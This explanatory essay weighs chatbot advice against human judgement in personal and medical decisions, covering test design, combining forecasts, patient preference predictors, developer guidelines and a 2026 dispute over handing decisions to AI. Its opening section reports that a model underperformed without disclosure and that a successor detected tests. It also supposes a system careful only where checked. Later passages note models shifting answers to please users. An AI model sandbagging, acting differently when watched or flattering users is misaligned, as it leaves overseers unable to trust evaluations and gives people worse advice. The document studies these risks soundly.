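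### When a system may recognise the test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some work without disclosing it, and that the model's successor showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A low score may therefore understate what a system can do, and a high score may not reflect how it treats people outside the test.

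Tests can also miss problems when the model has no such awareness. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

A tidy two-paragraph story about a job offer looks much more like a test than Nadia's late-night message does. With users' permission, a tester can compare the system's advice in real conversations with its advice on written test cases of similar difficulty. If the advice is right in 90% of the test cases and 80% of the real conversations, the 80% is the better estimate of how often the system will advise Nadia correctly.

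That comparison still needs cases whose answers someone eventually learns. A system that worked carefully only where people could check it would pass every such test, and its scores wouldn't measure the quality of the advice that nobody can check. Nobody has shown that current chatbots are selectively careful in this way when they give personal advice, but good scores on checkable cases can't rule it out.

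## How much weight to give the system's judgement

Suppose a tester has compared the chatbot with career counsellors on 400 people who had job offers like Nadia's. The chatbot was right about 80% of them and the counsellors about 70%, measured against informed and considered choice, with a 95% interval for the gap of 4 to 16 percentage points. The tester may conclude that, for similar people with similar files, the chatbot picks the option they would choose on reflection more often than a counsellor does. It doesn't follow that the chatbot is right about Nadia, that it would also do better if the standard were later well-being, or that she should do what it recommends. The test also compared the chatbot with a counsellor working alone, so it doesn't show how well Nadia would do by consulting both.

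### Combining a person's judgement with the system's

If the chatbot and the counsellor make unrelated mistakes, they agree in 62 of every 100 cases, and they are right in 56 of those 62, or 90%. In the other 38, the chatbot is right 24 times and the counsellor 14 times. If Nadia knows nothing else about a disagreement, she does best to side with the chatbot every time. That gets 80 cases right, the same as using the chatbot alone, so the counsellor's opinion should affect how confident she is but not what she does.

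To do better than the chatbot alone, Nadia needs some sign of which disputes the counsellor is right about. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people helped by an AI are more accurate than the AI alone. A model's help made people more accurate on hard two-choice questions, and a system's predictions made surrogates more accurate, but both groups remained less accurate than the AI alone. In the 2022 experiment, people with a model did better than the model alone, apparently because they deferred to it only when they didn't know the answer.

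This suggests following the more accurate judge unless you have relevant information that it lacks. Nadia's sister might know that Nadia has moved away twice and come back both times. She should give the chatbot that fact and ask again, without adding what she thinks it proves, because a model may change its answer to match her opinion. The chatbot also may not have information about what Nadia cares about most, and Nadia is the better source for that.

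A tester can check whether people use the rule well by recording every case where they overrule the system. Suppose the counsellor overrules the chatbot in 20 of 100 cases. The number of correct judgements rises from 80 to 84 if she is right in 12 of those cases, but falls to 74 if she is right in only seven. When there are two options, overruling the chatbot helps only if she is right more than half the time she does it.

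Numerical forecasts are easier to combine, because Nadia can average them. In the earlier invented example, the sister's forecasts of life satisfaction had an average squared error of 0.45 and the chatbot's had one of 0.37. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average of the two forecasts has a squared error of

(0.45 + 0.37 + 2 × 0.5 × √(0.45 × 0.37)) / 4 ≈ 0.31

which is lower than either. If the sister reads the chatbot's forecast before making her own, the correlation could easily be higher. Once it passes about 0.8, the same formula gives more than 0.37, so Nadia would do better to use the chatbot's forecast alone.

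### Informing, recommending, setting a default and deciding

The evidence a tester should ask for depends on what the system will do:

| Role | Example | What the tester should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The chatbot works out what Nadia would have left after rent | The facts are right, and it leaves out nothing important |
| Recommend | It advises her to stay and explains why | People choose better with its advice than with the advice they would otherwise get |
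| Set a default | A pension scheme saves 12% of her pay unless she objects | Results are good after objections, for each group of people, and objecting is easy |
| Decide | A hospital gives or withholds treatment on the system's word | The system alone does better than the system with a person checking it, grave errors included, and somebody with the right to do so has handed it the decision |

A system doesn't need better judgement than a person to inform them. For example, a chatbot that judges job offers worse than any counsellor can still remind Nadia about the rent.

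How well a default works depends on who objects to it. Suppose it is right for 80 people out of 100. If ten of the other 20 object, along with four of the 80, then 86 people end up with the right result. If only two of the 20 object, along with the same four, then 78 do, which is fewer than the 80 who would if nobody could object. Since about three-quarters of people in the UK trial said they had followed an AI's advice, a tester shouldn't assume that the people the default is wrong for will object.

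A recommendation can also become a default without anyone intending it. In their 2026 reply to critics of the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), Earp and colleagues discuss the worry that families will find it hard to resist a direct answer from the system, or will feel they have to prove it wrong. They respond that families could choose not to use the prediction, and that hospitals should have policies that keep people responsible for the decision. A tester could check whether these safeguards are enough by showing some surrogates a deliberately wrong prediction in practice cases and counting how many follow it.

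The stakes set how confident the system needs to be. If *p* is the chance that going is right for Nadia, she should go when

*p* > harm of a wrong "go" / (harm of a wrong "go" + harm of a wrong "stay")

Suppose a wrong "go" does 9 units of harm if she gives up her flat, and a wrong "stay" does 3. She should go only if *p* is above 75%. If she sublets the flat and tries the job for six months, a wrong "go" might do only 3 units of harm, which would lower the threshold to 50%. If a well-calibrated chatbot puts *p* at 65%, she has good reason to try the job for six months but not to give up her flat.

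Doctors can usually start her father Elias on a ventilator and withdraw it later, but if they withhold it, he may die. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% chance that he would refuse the ventilator. Someone who thinks wrongly withholding it is 20 times as bad as wrongly starting it should want that chance to be above 95% before withholding it, and so would start treatment while the family looks for better evidence. Elias might have set that ratio lower, though, if he most feared spending weeks on a machine.

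### Does accuracy give a system authority?

The argument for relying on the more accurate judge is that more patients would get the treatment that fits their values. Suppose a predictor picks that treatment in 80 cases out of 100 and relatives do so in 68. If relatives decide, 12 more patients in every 100 will get a treatment they would have refused or miss one they would have wanted. Relying on the predictor does not impose someone else's values on these patients, because the aim is to match their own.

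Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, replies that respecting people's autonomy is more than delivering the "right" treatments. He also argues that predicting what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen does not respect that patient's autonomy. In his main argument, a doctor has good reason to think that a patient who *can* decide would prefer to receive a placebo without knowing it. If acting on presumed values were enough to respect autonomy, the doctor could give the placebo without asking, which is plainly wrong. Annoni still sees a use for predictors, since they could honour a patient's individual identity and relieve relatives of some of the burden.

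Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply to him in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. They agree that respecting autonomy is more than satisfying preferences, and say they never claimed otherwise. But they think the placebo argument fails, because the choice of a patient who is able to choose has clear priority and deception undermines it. If the patient can't choose, they think doctors should look for other expressions of the patient's autonomy, first in an advance directive and then in the values the patient held while competent. They argue that following those values, though imperfect, respects the patient more than relying only on other people's view of his best interests. They add that if respect always required explicit consent to the specific act, emergency treatment of unconscious people would also violate autonomy, as would research on stored tissue whose donors gave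 only broad consent.

The reply seems right about Elias, but only because he can't choose. It isn't a reason to overrule Nadia, however accurate her chatbot is. Earp and colleagues say explicitly that they don't want predictions to override people who can still decide.

Taken strictly, Annoni's objection isn't a reason to prefer relatives either. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, where patients weigh the options and decide for themselves, from autonomy as authenticity, where decisions fit their preferences. Neither a predictor nor Nadia's guess gives Elias sovereignty. The predictor could serve authenticity better than she does, except perhaps if his preferences are unusual for his age or background.

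Some critics want the decision-maker to understand the patient's reasons as well as predict the choice. Earp and colleagues respond in the 2026 paper that knowing *whether* a grandfather wants treatment helps even if nobody knows why, and that relatives who predict so poorly probably don't often know his reasons either. A model could also cite an old email as a reason, which the family could assess for themselves.

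Funer and Hempeler point out that a predicted preference still differs from one that the patient has thought about and authorised others to use. One proposal narrows the difference by having the predictor draft an advance directive while the person is well. Elias would correct and approve the draft, so anyone who followed it later would be carrying out his own decision. Nadia can do something similar when she lets a program manage her pension, as long as she can take the decision back.

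### What patients and surrogates want

Most patients like the idea of a predictor. In a survey cited in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want one included in decisions about their care if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not. Supporters mentioned a better chance of getting the treatment they wanted and a lighter burden on their families. When accurate prediction conflicts with sparing their families stress, most patients put accuracy first.

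Of the 26 experienced surrogates researchers interviewed about prediction software, 21 supported it, but they overwhelmingly thought the surrogate should decide how to make the decision, including whether to use the software. This creates a conflict when a patient would want the prediction followed but the surrogate would rather rely on her own sense of what is best.

These findings support giving surrogates a prediction much more than they support letting software decide. The survey questions were about including a predictor in the process, and respondents had to imagine one that worked. Twenty-six interviews are too few to show how common the surrogates' view is. But hospitals don't have to settle the conflict the same way for everyone, because they can ask patients like Elias beforehand whose judgement should count and by which standard.

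### What developers want their models to do

*Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. It lists a user's stated wish as one of several things for Claude to consider, along with the goal behind the request, the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term flourishing. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, Anthropic wants it to voice its concerns and then respect the user's wishes. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, while someone who relies on Claude for emotional support probably needs other people too.

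In Nadia's case, this seems to mean that Claude should draft the email, point out the rent and leave the choice to her. Asking what she would endorse on reflection is close to the standard of informed and considered choice. Anthropic admits that it is difficult to weigh a user's well-being against the risk of paternalism, and that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. In the caregiver study, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 often gave way to people who wanted a worse treatment.

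OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wants its models to help users "make their own best decisions" and to avoid steering them with an agenda. Models should give priority to OpenAI's rules, then to the app's developer, then to the user. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, so two apps built on the same model may advise Nadia differently. A tester should therefore test the app she uses. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the document has changed substantially since 2024, and that publishing it lets people question how the company's models treat them.

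Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes an Anthropic policy, in force since 12 November 2026, that requires qualified human oversight when customers use Claude for decisions affecting people's health, finances, legal rights or livelihoods. This requirement rules out the last role in the table for such decisions, whatever gap a tester has measured. Customers must also tell the people affected that they are using AI.

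### The argument of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand many more decisions to AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people will want to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

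Anthropic's rivals had spoken up for human control without naming the company. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that belief in a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who holds it thinks a handover would be good. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

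Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He said Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

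Both accounts could be true, because Amodei was describing his own view and Mills was partly describing the views of his employees. Amodei's distinction also explains the February remark fairly well, if he had tasks like driving in mind. It fits less easily with his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes one possible future in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, though he added that this could derive from human values. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

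Personal advice falls on both sides of Amodei's line. Crash statistics can show that a car drives itself more safely than its owner does, because nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, and the owner still chooses the destination. Managing Nadia's pension is a similar task once she has decided when to retire and whom to leave money to. Deciding whether to leave her sister and her choir is like choosing the destination.
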